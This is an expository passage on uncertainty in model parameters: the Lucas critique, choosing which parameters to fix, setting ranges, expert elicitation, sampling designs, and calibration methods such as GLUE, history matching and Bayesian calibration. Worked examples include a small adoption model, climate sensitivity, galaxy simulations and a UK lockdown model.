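A past change in a driver can be used to estimate a parameter only if the parameter itself stayed the same. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that many parameters in the models then used to judge economic policy would change when policy did. Earlier data had shown that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. If a central bank relies on that pattern and allows more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment rises again. The estimated relationship described how people behaved under the old policy, and the new policy changed their behaviour.

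Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. It implies that evaluating a policy requires parameters that stay the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences or the technology available to firms. Many economists reserve the word "structural" for such parameters.

The same problem can arise in the small model. When prices fall 5-fold a year, customers have a reason to wait to buy. When the fall slows, they gain less by waiting, so they may respond more strongly to each price cut. The estimate of b = 0.25 assumed that b was the same in both years. But b = 0.30 in the original year and 0.36 in the year of slower price falls would fit both years just as well, and price would account for 60% of the original growth instead of half.

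The truck model has a similar weakness. Its buyers expect operating costs to rise by 2.5% a year, even in a stress test where diesel prices rise by 50% a year from 2027 to 2032. Real operators would presumably revise their expectations. Those expectations also affect what we can learn from past policy changes. In April 2026 the Australian government suspended its road charge on diesel for heavy vehicles, and by August it had restored the charge in full. An operator choosing a truck to keep for 12 years could sensibly ignore such a short suspension, so the response to it would be a poor basis for predicting the response to a permanent change of the same size.

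Building a model from preferences and technology gives a reason to expect stable parameters, and other researchers can check that reason. It doesn't guarantee stability, because the modeller may have misunderstood the preferences or the technology.

### Choosing which parameters to fix

Alegre Canton shows that when the data can't determine every parameter, the choice of which to fix and which to estimate can matter more than the amount of data.

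One example is a model of a firm that decides each year whether to operate in a market. The firm pays an entry cost when it enters and a fixed cost for each year it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. Data on when firms enter and leave can't identify all three amounts. In one case, the entry cost is 9, the fixed cost is 5.5 and the scrap value is 10, and a payment due in a year is worth 95% of the same payment today. Raising the scrap value by 1, raising the entry cost by 0.95 and lowering the fixed cost by 0.05 would leave all of the firm's decisions unchanged, so the data would fit both sets of values equally well.

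- A firm that enters pays 0.95 more, and in return gets a claim to an extra 1 next year, which is worth 0.95 today.
- A firm already in the market gains 1 if it leaves now. If it stays another year, it gains 0.95 from the later scrap value and 0.05 from the lower fixed cost, which also makes 1.

No choice has become more or less attractive compared with its alternative, so firms behave exactly as before, and no amount of data on their behaviour would reveal the difference.

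The difference does matter if the government introduces a 20% tax on profits after the fixed cost. If an economist sets the scrap value too high by 1, the resulting fixed cost will be wrong by only 0.05, but setting the fixed cost too high by 1 will make the scrap value wrong by 20. Accordingly, Alegre Canton finds that errors in the scrap value barely affect the predicted response to the tax, while errors in the fixed cost affect it strongly. Of the 14 earlier studies the paper lists, ten set the scrap value and four set the fixed cost.

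Data can contain too little information to estimate a parameter even when there are more statistics to match than parameters. The monetary-policy model mentioned in the first section has ten parameters and 33 statistics, but the data contain very little information about three of the parameters. Of the ways to divide the parameters into fixed and estimated ones, 60 passed Alegre Canton's reliability test, and all 60 fix these three. The original study's main estimate, of how much central bank announcements change people's beliefs about the economy, was 0.675. Alegre Canton calculated how far that estimate could move if the fixed parameters were wrong by about 5% of their plausible ranges, in the worst combination. It stays between 0.67 and 0.68 with the best choice of which parameters to fix, but can be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.23 with the worst.

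The most fragile choices are those that fix how long a monetary shock lasts. Fixing the three parameters that have to stay fixed does almost no harm, so a parameter that is hard to estimate isn't necessarily a problem. The truck operators' trust in charging stations was both hard to estimate and a problem. In simulations, raising the sample size from 150 to 500 reduced random error but changed the bias from the original study's choice by less than 1%.

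The method covers only small errors around a starting estimate, and its ranking depends on the ranges the economist considers plausible. Where large errors are possible, Alegre Canton recommends examining the parameters' whole ranges instead.

### Whether a simpler model would help

A sceptic might say that the modeller caused these problems by including too many parameters. Without releases and attention, the small model has only one unknown, b, and the record fixes it at 0.50.

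Leaving out releases and attention means setting g and k to zero, which gives the price-only fit. That fit gives 4.0 years under the slower price fall, and its user cannot tell that 1.7 years was equally consistent with the record. A colleague who keeps only releases gets 1.7 years and is just as confident. Khatami and colleagues make a related point about a rainfall model in which one parameter sets how much rain can be caught before it reaches the soil. Setting that parameter to zero removes the process, which in effect produces a different model. Beven writes that avoiding equifinality would for now mean "imposing artificial constraints on the modelling problem".

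But Beven also complains that modellers rarely look for smaller models that predict equally well, and lists this among the subjects that need research. The small model can be simplified in two ways without hiding anything. One is to drop the drivers and say only that log-odds grow by 0.81 a year. This gives 1.7 years if conditions hold, and it clearly can't be used to predict what happens if prices fall more slowly.

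The other keeps price and merges releases and attention into a single term, R:

G = b ln(c) + R

One clean year with a slower price fall is now enough to identify both unknowns, giving b = 0.25 and R = 0.41. Merging g and k loses nothing here because the effect of a price change never depended on them separately. But with g and k merged, the model cannot predict what would happen if releases halved.

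## Choosing ranges and sampling them

A modeller who wants to know what happens if releases halve has to keep b, g and k separate, and so needs a range for each. The upper limit of 0.5 for b, where price accounts for all of the recorded growth, follows only if none of the three effects can be negative. If frequent releases annoyed customers and slowed growth, g would be negative and b could exceed 0.5.

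### Limits and similar cases

Physics sometimes supplies a firmer limit. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. When the IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, compared published estimates, it excluded negative values because they would mean that the planet cools in response to extra heating. No such rule sets the upper end. The IPCC notes that limited computing time forces researchers to stop somewhere, and that they generally cover the values experts consider possible, such as 0 to 10°C. If a study originally included higher values, cutting it off at 10°C changes its median and upper bound.

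A modeller can also borrow estimates from similar cases. Suppose five earlier software services had values of b between 0.1 and 0.35. If the new service is of the same kind, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it has a one in three chance of being the lowest or highest and falling outside that range. With 19 earlier cases, the chance would be one in ten. If the new service differs in kind, as electric trucks do from diesel ones, the range should be wider still.

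### Asking experts

Few experts have an opinion about b, but many could estimate the share after a price cut, and the modeller can calculate b from their estimates. In the small model, halving the price adds 0.69b to the log-odds, so a 20% share would rise to 22% if b = 0.2 and to 26% if b = 0.5.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* tested a four-step way of asking experts for a range. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the limits. The usual three-point method fixes the confidence level in advance. Suppose she puts a parameter b between 0.1 and 0.3 with 60% confidence. If the modeller wants a 90% range and treats her uncertainty as a normal distribution, the range must be 1.95 times as wide, or roughly 0 to 0.4.

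A range taken from experts' judgments is probably too narrow. In three studies, of 21, 24 and 34 experts in public health and ecology, 80% intervals contained the true value only 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3). If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have had to be about 29% wider to contain the true value 80% of the time. A correction of that size may not be enough at the extremes. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) looked at 10,189 expert forecasts and found that a few enormous percentage errors kept the average error from stabilizing.

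Cooke's method of structured questioning tests experts as well as consulting them. A typical panel has 11 experts. Each gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity and for about 14 check questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. About one true answer in ten should fall outside an expert's 5th-to-95th percentile range. If six of the 14 do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since an accurate expert would do that badly about once in 700 attempts. Organisers can then give more weight to the experts who did well.

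In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested such weights on questions that had not been used to set them. The weighted combinations scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of 49 studies because their distributions were narrower, though their stated uncertainty was somewhat less accurate. For a sweep, leaving out the true value is usually worse than including some unnecessary runs, so equal weights are a reasonable choice.

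Averaging the experts' limits is worse. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their limits gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Averaging the two probability distributions avoids this, and in a sweep the modeller can run the whole span from 0 to 11.

Experts have usually seen the same record as the modeller. An expert who knows that the share doubled in a year will choose b with that in mind. If the modeller then keeps only the runs that reproduce that year, she has used the same evidence twice. The IPCC warned that expert-based ranges for climate sensitivity could produce overconfident estimates for this reason.

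### Looking for the point where the answer changes

A modeller can also choose a range to find where the model's answer changes, rather than to contain the true value. The ends of such a range need not be plausible. Suppose that a company will retrain its staff now only if the service will do half the work within three years, and that the price fall has slowed to 2-fold a year. The wait in years is 1.386/(0.81 − 0.92b), which exceeds three when b exceeds 0.38. The company can then ask its experts whether b is above 0.38, which is easier to answer than what b is.

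Confusing these two purposes can mislead readers or hide an important result. If the modeller raised b to 0.5 only to see what would happen, a reader might mistake the resulting 3.9 years for her view of what is plausible. But if she keeps to believable values, say b between 0 and 0.3, the wait is under three years in every run, and the company never learns that a slightly higher value would reverse its decision. Modellers should therefore state the purpose of any range they publish.

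### Grids, random draws and evenly spread samples

The small model has six inputs to vary, because the three drivers need ranges too. A *full grid*, which runs every combination of the values chosen for each input, is a slow and wasteful way to sample them. With ten values per input, it needs a million runs, which would take 12 days at one second each and still try only ten values of b.

With *random draws*, each run uses a new value for every input, drawn at random from that input's range. The number of runs no longer depends on the number of inputs. If 63% of 1,000 runs reach half within two years, the standard error of that percentage is 1.5 percentage points, whether the model has three inputs or thirty. Quadrupling the runs halves the error. But random points leave gaps and form clusters. With ten draws, any given tenth of b's range has a 35% chance of getting none.

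Michael McKay, Richard Beckman and William Conover published a remedy in 1979, the *Latin hypercube*. For four runs that vary b and g, it works like this:

1. Divide each range into four equal slices.
2. Draw one value from each slice, say 0.05, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.44 for b, and 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.11 for g.
3. Shuffle the list for g, which might give 0.08, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.04.
4. Pair the lists in order, so that the first run has b = 0.05 and g = 0.08, the second has b = 0.21 and g = 0.02, and so on.

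Every slice of every range now gets exactly one run. But an unlucky shuffle can still pair low values of b with low values of g, and high with high, and then the modeller can't separate their effects. The modeller also has to choose the number of runs in advance.

*Sobol sequences*, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced in 1967, largely avoid both problems. They are deterministic, and each new value lands in the middle of a gap between earlier ones. For b, the sequence might begin 0.25, 0.375, 0.125, 0.1875, 0.4375. The other inputs take their values in different orders, chosen so that the combinations also spread evenly. The modeller can stop when the results settle, or add more runs without discarding any. Plain random draws would be enough for a model as quick as this one, but the better designs are worth using when a single run takes hours.

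### Changing one parameter at a time

Much published work uses none of these designs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) reports that the most popular practice is to change one input at a time while holding the others fixed.

Varying one parameter at a time can miss the worst case, as the small model shows. If we ignore the record, keep the drivers as they were, and set b, g and k to the middle of their ranges, the share rises from 20% to 50% in 1.1 years. Setting any one of the three to zero lengthens the wait to about 1.7 years, but setting both b and g to zero lengthens it to 3.5 years, and if all three are zero the share never rises.

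Saltelli and Annoni use geometry to argue that changing one parameter at a time leaves most of the space unexplored when there are many parameters. If the ranges of two parameters form the sides of a square, these runs lie on a cross through the centre, within the circle that touches all four sides. That circle covers 79% of the square. The equivalent ball covers 52% of the cube for three parameters, and only 0.25% for ten. Saltelli (2016) therefore puts the unexplored part at 99.75% for a model with ten inputs, and recommends spreading the points as evenly as possible through the whole space.

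Unexplored combinations of parameters don't matter if the parameters' effects add up. G is a sum, so changing one parameter at a time fully describes it. But the wait is 1.386 divided by G, so the effect of losing one term depends on how much the others contribute. In a more complicated model, modellers seldom know beforehand whether effects add up. Single changes are still useful for finding bugs, because the input that made the program fail is obvious. To measure how much each input matters, guidelines quoted by the JRC (2010), the European Commission's research centre, recommend letting all the other inputs vary at the same time.

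### Linked parameters

When all the parameters vary at once, drawing linked ones independently can produce combinations that don't fit the recorded data. Here b, g and k are linked because 1.61b + 7g + 0.2k must equal 0.81 to match the recorded year. Each can still take almost any value in its own range, so the link can't be seen from the ranges alone. If the modeller draws the three independently, growth G averages 1.22 instead of the recorded 0.81, and only about 6% of the draws come within 0.05 of the recorded value.

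The modeller can easily build in the link here by drawing b and g, then solving for k. For example, with b = 0.3 and g = 0.03, k has to be 0.59. If k comes out negative or above 4, she discards the draw. Few models can be solved this directly, so modellers usually draw from wide ranges and check each run against the record afterwards.

Drivers can be linked too. Since launches of cheaper models raise both c and r, a run with a very fast price fall and hardly any releases describes an unlikely year. One year's record can't show how c and r vary together, so the modeller may have to estimate that from other services.

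### The same range, spaced differently

Suppose the modeller doubts whether the recorded year was typical and lets G range from 0.4 to 1.2. The time to a 50% share is 1.386/G, so it ranges from 1.2 to 3.5 years. If she spreads her runs evenly over G, 63% of them reach that share within two years. A colleague who uses the same equation and limits but spreads his runs evenly over the time gets 37%.

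Both did the arithmetic correctly. The slower half of the range of times, from 2.3 to 3.5 years, corresponds to values of G between 0.4 and 0.6, only a quarter of its range. The colleague therefore puts half his runs where she puts a quarter of hers. Each might say that they had no reason to favour any value over another, but by spreading their runs evenly, he favours slow growth and she favours short times.

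| Runs spread evenly over | Share of runs that reach 50% within two years | Average time of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| growth, G | 63% | 1.9 years |
| the logarithm of G | 50% | 2.1 years |
| time | 37% | 2.3 years |

Spacing the runs evenly over the logarithm has the advantage of giving the same answer for growth as for time. It is still a choice, since it gives values of G between 0.4 and 0.6 as many runs as values between 0.8 and 1.2. The three percentages are probabilities only if the modeller can defend the spacing as a description of her beliefs.

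A point forecast made with the average value of every parameter can differ from the average of the ensemble. When the runs are evenly spread over G, the average G is 0.8, and a run at G = 0.8 takes 1.7 years, but the runs average 1.9 years. Lowering G from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 1.7 years to the wait, while raising it to 1.2 takes off only 0.6, so the slow runs pull the average up. The median is safer here because only G varies and the wait always shrinks as G rises. Half the runs have a G below 0.8, so half take longer than 1.7 years.

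### Climate sensitivity

The spacing problem also affects estimates of climate sensitivity. In 2005, David Frame and colleagues estimated the sensitivity from 20th-century observations. The IPCC reports that their 5–95% range was 1.2 to 11.8°C when they assumed beforehand that all values of the sensitivity were equally likely. When they instead assumed that all values of the *transient climate response* were equally likely (the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year), the range for the sensitivity was 1.2 to 5.2°C.

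A second case has almost the same mathematics as the small model. Forster and Gregory estimated the climate *feedback parameter*, the extra heat that the Earth sheds for each degree of warming, at 2.3 ± 1.4 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of heating. The sensitivity, which is the warming caused by that doubling, is 3.7 divided by the feedback parameter, just as the wait is 1.386 divided by G. This gives a range of 1.0 to 4.1°C. Converting the estimate to even spacing in the sensitivity changes the range to 1.2 to 14.2°C.

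These studies weighted every value by how well it matched observations, but the spacing still mattered because the observations did little to rule out high sensitivities. Frame and colleagues recommended even spacing in whichever quantity the researcher wants to estimate. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves disagreed. They wrote in their abstract, reproduced in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), that even spacing in the sensitivity has "unacceptable properties" and that more reasonable assumptions lower the upper 95% limit to about 4°C.

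Nic Lewis, another critic, reanalysed Frame's data with methods meant to make the result depend only on the observations. His *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014) reports that even spacing gives an upper 95% bound nearly three times as high as those methods do. At a sensitivity of 5°C, his preferred starting distribution has less than a hundredth of its peak weight, and he concedes that most climate scientists would call it ridiculous. He argues that it reflects how much the data can reveal at each value, not anyone's prior beliefs. Lewis also found an error in the original calculation. In a 2014 correction to their paper, Frame, Booth and colleagues raised their upper bound from 11.6 to 14.5°C but stood by their conclusion that the starting assumptions matter.

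A modeller can report results honestly without settling this argument. The IPCC calls it good practice to test how results change under different starting assumptions. *Robust Bayesian uncertainty analysis of climate system properties* (2007) went further, using a set of starting distributions and reporting the highest and lowest probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. The equivalent for the small model would be to report that between 37% and 63% of runs arrive within two years, depending on the spacing.

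Better evidence also reduces the influence of the choice of spacing. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, combined the historical record with studies of feedback processes and of ancient climates. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C when they varied their assumptions. A 66% range is narrower than a 5–95% range, but the evidence from ancient climates also strengthened the case against values above 4.5°C, where the choice of spacing had mattered so much with the earlier observations.

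## Checking runs against the record

The test used so far, which keeps a run of the small model only if it reproduces the recorded growth of 0.81, is too strict. The recorded figure comes from a survey with its own error, and no equation this simple describes a market exactly, so even a run with the right values of b, g and k would probably miss it slightly. The modeller needs a rule for how large a miss to tolerate, and GLUE, history matching and Bayesian calibration each provide one.

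### GLUE

Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, introduced *generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation*, or GLUE, for models of river catchments. It allows for equifinality by keeping many parameter sets instead of searching for the best one. For the small model, it could work like this:

1. Draw many sets of values for b, g and k, and run the model with each.
2. Score each run by how closely it matches the record. The modeller chooses the scoring rule. Suppose she uses 1 − (miss/0.3)², where the miss is the gap between the run's growth and 0.81. A perfect match scores 1.
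3. Drop the poor runs, here those that score zero or less because they miss by 0.3 or more.
4. Divide each remaining score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1, and use them as weights.

Four runs are enough to show the arithmetic.

| b | g | k | Growth | Score | Weight | Years to 50% if drivers hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 49% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 29% | 2.2 |
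| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 0.45 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 1.22 | below zero | dropped | |

The runs that reach half within two years have 71% of the weight. Squaring the scores would favour close matches more strongly and raise that share to 77%. The modeller chose both the scoring rule and the value of 0.3.

### History matching

Oil engineers used the term *history matching* for adjusting a model of a reservoir until it reproduced the past production and pressure. Statisticians at Durham University turned the search for one match into a search for all of them, as Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2014) explain in *Galaxy Formation*. The method gives no marks for a good fit. It only discards runs that are too far from the data, using a measure called *implausibility*:

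I = |z − f| / √(Vₑ + V_d)

Here z is the observation, f is the run's output, Vₑ is the variance of the observation error and V_d is the variance of the *model discrepancy*, the gap between model and reality that remains even at the best parameter values. The usual rule is to discard a run if I is above 3.

Suppose the survey of growth has a standard error of 0.08, and the modeller thinks that her equation, even at its best, would typically be off by 0.06. The combined error is the square root of 0.08² + 0.06², or 0.10, and a run may miss by up to three times that, or 0.30. Runs with growth between 0.51 and 1.11 survive, and they take between 1.2 and 2.7 years to reach a 50% share if the drivers hold. These limits are the same as in the GLUE example, but here they follow from two stated errors that a critic can challenge separately. If the modeller changed her equation's error from 0.06 to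 zero, the range would be 1.3 to 2.4 years, and if she raised it to 0.15, the range would be about 1 to 4.6 years.

The cut-off of 3 comes from a 1994 result by Friedrich Pukelsheim, summarised in *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), that at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. The modeller therefore doesn't have to assume that errors are normally distributed, in which case the figure would be 99.7%.

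A cut-off that is safe for one observation can be too strict when applied to many. Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, compared simulations of particle collisions with 29 kinds of measurement. If each true value has a 95% chance of lying within its error margin, independently of the others, all 29 do so only 23% of the time, so requiring a match on all of them would usually reject a perfect model. The team aimed instead for runs that matched about 400 of their 432 data points.

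In the small model, about 36% of independent draws from the original ranges pass the test. History matching removes the other combinations but does not narrow the range of b, because g and k can compensate for any value of b from 0 to 0.5. If the price fall now slows to 2-fold a year, the runs that pass take between 1.2 and 6.3 years, compared with 1.7 to 3.9 years when runs had to match the record exactly. The slowest run has b = 0.32, no effect from releases or attention, and growth at the bottom of the permitted range.

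Iskauskas and colleagues call the surviving runs "non-implausible" and warn that the term does not necessarily mean a good fit. Implausibility can be low because the run is close to the data or because the stated errors are large, so a modeller who claims a large enough model discrepancy can keep any run. Unlike a 95% interval, the surviving region has no probability attached to it.

### Narrowing 17 parameters at once

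Vernon and colleagues used history matching on Galform, a simulation of how galaxies form. Cosmologists could give only ranges for its 17 inputs, such as the rate at which cold gas turns into stars. One run takes about 20 hours. The team compared runs with the observed number of galaxies at each level of brightness, counted separately for young blue and old red galaxies. They began with 993 runs spread across the input ranges, and none gave an acceptable match.

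The cosmologists couldn't run Galform often enough to search the whole space, so they built an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the simulator's output for untried inputs and estimates how wrong each prediction may be. The variance of that error goes under the square root in the implausibility formula, with the other two variances. They discarded the inputs the emulator showed to be implausible, ran Galform again within the remaining region, and fitted a better emulator there. The share of the original space that remained fell from 14.9% after the first wave to 5.9%, 1.6%, 0.26% and finally 0.039%. In the last wave, 306 runs passed a stricter cut-off of 2.5 and were better matches than any found before.

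In the first three waves, the team ignored each input set's worst-matching output, because the emulator might have predicted it badly, and applied cut-offs of 2.7 and 2.3 to the second and third worst. The usual cut-off of 3 is a convention, and experienced users depart from it.

In 17 dimensions, a region with 0.039% of the starting volume is as large as a box that keeps 63% of the width of each range. The cosmologists were surprised at how far the region still stretched in some directions. A small percentage can also reflect wide starting ranges. Iskauskas and colleagues tested two rival models of how quarks and gluons turn into observable particles. One kept about a two-thousandth of its starting volume and the other less than a trillionth, partly because the second had more parameters and wider starting ranges.

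Vernon and colleagues estimated the discrepancy for Galform partly by running the simulation on 40 different portions of the simulated universe to see how much the arrangement of dark matter affected the results. They also relied on a cosmologist's judgement about the model's known faults, such as the rate at which its galaxies age. They describe that judgement as necessarily subjective, and they tested how much the results depended on it.

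Sometimes no run matches the record closely enough to keep. Vernon and colleagues treat this as a strong warning about the simulator or the data, and *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) recommends revisiting both the model and the discrepancy. Revisiting only the discrepancy is not enough, because a large enough value would let any model pass. The same 2025 study assumed no discrepancy because earlier work had matched the data, but a match is weak evidence for that assumption, as the small model's three perfect fits showed.

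### Bayesian calibration with a discrepancy term

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a more demanding method in 2001. Like history matching, it assumes that

observation = model output at the best parameter values + discrepancy + observation error

*Feature calibration for computer models* (2023) explains that history matching needs only averages and variances for these terms. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method needs full probability distributions, including a *prior* for the parameters, which is the probability of each value before anyone looked at the record. The modeller multiplies the prior for each value by the probability of the record under that value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of each parameter value given the record.

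If growth G in the small model has a uniform prior from 0.4 to 1.2, and both errors are normal with the same sizes as before, the posterior for G is close to normal, centered around 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Its 95% range is 0.61 to 1.01, which corresponds to reaching a 50% share in 1.4 to 2.3 years. The probability of reaching that share within two years is 88%.

One observation also makes the result depend much less on whether the spacing is even over growth or over time. Without the record, even spacing gave 63% over growth and 37% over time. With the recorded year included, the figures are 88% and 81%.

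*Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* notes that this method confounds the parameters with the discrepancy. The recorded 0.81 might be 0.75 from price, releases and attention plus 0.06 from something the equation leaves out, such as a rival's long outage, or it might be 0.87 from the three drivers minus 0.06 from the omitted influence. The record contains only the total, so it can't distinguish the two cases. If the omitted influence doesn't recur, the wait is 1.8 years in the first case and 1.6 in the second. The gap is small here because the modeller allowed only a small discrepancy. With a large one, the estimate of what the drivers contributed would depend mostly on the prior.

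Bayesian methods return a posterior even when no run fits. Suppose the parameter ranges were so low that no run could grow by more than 0.3. The best run would have an implausibility of 5.1, and history matching would discard every run. A Bayesian calibration would put nearly all the probability in a narrow range just below 0.3, which would look like a confident estimate. Vernon and colleagues therefore recommend history matching first, even for a modeller who wants probabilities. They often stop there themselves, either because they don't believe the model has a single true set of inputs or because they can't tell beforehand whether any good set exists.

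### The dispute over GLUE

GLUE also produces weights that add up to 1, and users tend to read them as probabilities. Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini objected in 2006 that the informal scores people use in GLUE break the rules of statistical learning. Under those rules, processing the data in two batches should give the same weights as processing them all at once, and more data should generally leave the modeller better informed.

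A common score in hydrology breaks the first rule. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the run's error variance to the variance of the river flow. Suppose run A has a ratio of 0.2 in the first half of the record and 0.6 in the second, while run B has 0.4 in both. If the flow varied equally in each half, both runs have a ratio of 0.4 over the whole record and score 0.6, so they get equal weight. But if a modeller scores the halves separately and multiplies the scores, A gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and B gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so B now gets more weight from the same data.

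The score is also not adjusted for the length of the record. If one run scores 0.6 and another 0.5, the first gets 1.2 times the weight of the second, whether the record covers ten days or ten years. With a formal likelihood, the better run's relative weight would keep increasing as the record grew.

Beven replies that a formal likelihood does this far too strongly. *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration* (2014), a self-described polemic, defends GLUE by distinguishing two kinds of error. *Aleatory* errors are random and average out over a long record. *Epistemic* errors come from lack of knowledge and may not average out. For example, a few rain gauges may miss the centre of one storm and catch the centre of the next. In some storms the record shows more water leaving a catchment than fell on it as rain, which is impossible unless a measurement is wrong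 or water came from elsewhere. Errors in one storm also affect the next, because the model then starts with the wrong amount of water in its soil.

If a formal likelihood treats such errors as random, each day of flawed data counts as new evidence. As a result, a 1% difference in error variance became a 145-fold difference in likelihood over 1,000 days. GLUE's looser scores retain more parameter sets, which its defenders consider the right response to data that contain less information than they seem to.

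A statistician could answer that the assumed errors are at fault and that a richer error model would fix the problem. One referee of the 2014 paper said that such models can be "infinitely complex". The paper's reply is that nobody could work out the right complex model when the errors are arbitrary and may change in future. It also concedes that a method which allows for epistemic errors can't guarantee a formal probabilistic interpretation, and may fail in prediction, as formal methods do.

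Mantovan and Todini are right that GLUE weights are not probabilities, and neither the 71% nor the 77% in the small example is one. Beven is right that obeying the rules of probability gives no protection when the stated errors are wrong. Both sides can use the 2014 paper's most useful proposal, which is to check the data for contradictions before running any model and leave out storms with impossible records. For the small model, this would mean finding out whether the survey asked the same kinds of customers in both years.

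### Thirty versions of a lockdown

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, compared a set of runs with what happened. In May 2020, they had forecast that the UK economy would be 21.5% smaller in the second quarter than at the end of 2019. The official estimate was 22.1%. The median forecast by institutions and financial firms was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was about 30%. They later investigated how much of their success was luck.

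Their model follows 55 industries that buy from one another. Its results depend most on how much labour they assume the lockdown took from each industry and how they treat shortages of inputs. They wrote six scenarios for the labour loss, with averages from 3% to 28%. Under the strictest rule for shortages, production falls in proportion to the scarcest input, even a trivial one. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals, so closing restaurants would eventually stop steel production. Under the loosest rule, any input can replace any other, so a steelmaker could use meals in place of iron. Three rules in between draw on a survey that asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months.

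Six scenarios and five rules make 30 runs. In 28 of them, the error in total output for April to June was at most roughly 10 percentage points. The other two combined the strictest rule with the two most severe scenarios and predicted that output would fall by about half, some 30 points more than it did.

Total output was a weak test, because an error in the labour scenario could offset an error in the substitution rule. A severe scenario with free substitution gave about the same total as a milder one with less substitution. Under the mildest scenario, four of the five rules gave a downturn 8 to 12 points too shallow, while the strictest rule gave one that was too deep. The team judged the runs on both total output and output by industry, where average errors ranged from about 10% to 20%.

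They deliberately didn't search for the best-fitting values, because there had been only one such lockdown and a model tuned to it would have fitted its peculiarities. Instead they tested how other values would have changed the forecast. The original forecast missed total output by 0.6 points and the average industry by 13.5. After they improved the data on inventories and revised how consumers spend, the closest equivalent run was more accurate by industry but missed total output by 2.5 points, so some of the original forecast's accuracy on the total was luck.

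The labour scenario behind the forecast used the Italian government's list of essential industries rather than British rules. The scenario that followed British rules had much smaller labour losses because those rules closed few industries, but many British firms shut voluntarily. The Italian list happened to capture more of that behaviour. Even so, the run that the team selected as the best compromise put vehicle production at about 63% of its normal level, when the actual figure was slightly above 20%, and air transport at about 50%, when the actual figure was 3%. Likely explanations include voluntary closures and shortages of imported parts. The model does not include import shortages, and changing the labour scenario or the substitution rule could not add them.

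### When the equations are wrong

In the small model, the share can eventually approach 100%. If some customers will never use the service, the share has a lower ceiling. With a ceiling of 60%, an S-shaped curve through the same two points, 10% and 20%, takes 2.5 years to reach 50% instead of 1.7. With a ceiling of 40%, it never reaches 50%, a result that no values of b, g and k in the original equation can produce while matching the record.

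The discrepancy term doesn't help, because all three curves fit the recorded year perfectly and diverge only later. A modeller who sizes the term from past misfits accounts only for errors that have already appeared. If she suspects a ceiling, she can add it as a parameter and sweep it, so that an error in the equation becomes uncertainty about a parameter's value, but she can do this only for errors she thinks of.

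Another precaution is to run a rival model. Iskauskas and colleagues used history matching on two models of particle formation and kept the rest of the simulation the same, so that any difference in the results came from the models' equations. For most measurements, the surviving runs of both models agreed with each other and with the data. For the energy of particles that contain a bottom quark, one model's runs formed a wide band that included the data, while the other's formed a narrower band that lay slightly below the data in the middle of the range. Someone using only the second model might have taken the narrow band as a sign of precision.

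Population projections can differ greatly between models. Pielke's *What Demographic Prediction Can and Cannot Achieve* summarises a 2026 preprint that he wrote with Samuele Lo Piano, Marta Kuc-Czarnecka and Andrea Saltelli. They ran four models of world population 1,024 times in all, varying the main assumptions. By 2075, the choice of model accounted for 96–98% of the variance in the results, and fertility assumptions for about 2%. Two of the models stayed broadly within the range of United Nations forecasts. Most runs of the third, Lee-Carter, came out well below 4 billion people, and the fourth, Lotka-Volterra, reached 15 to 25 billion.

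Those percentages depend heavily on which models the team included. If four models gave averages of 10, 10, 3.5 and 20 billion people, each with a standard deviation of 1 billion, model choice would account for 97% of the variance. That share would fall to 90% without the highest model and to zero without the two outlying ones. The outlying models in the preprint are also the least convincing. Demographers developed Lee-Carter to forecast death rates, and Lotka-Volterra comes from the study of predators and prey. Pielke himself suggests that Lotka-Volterra overestimates growth when survival improves. The preprint is good evidence that a sweep within one model can miss most of the disagreement between models, but much weaker evidence that informed demographers are uncertain by tens of billions of people.

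Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) observe in *The use of multiple models within an organisation* that the parties to a debate commonly bring their own models without sharing the specifications, which makes a proper comparison impossible.

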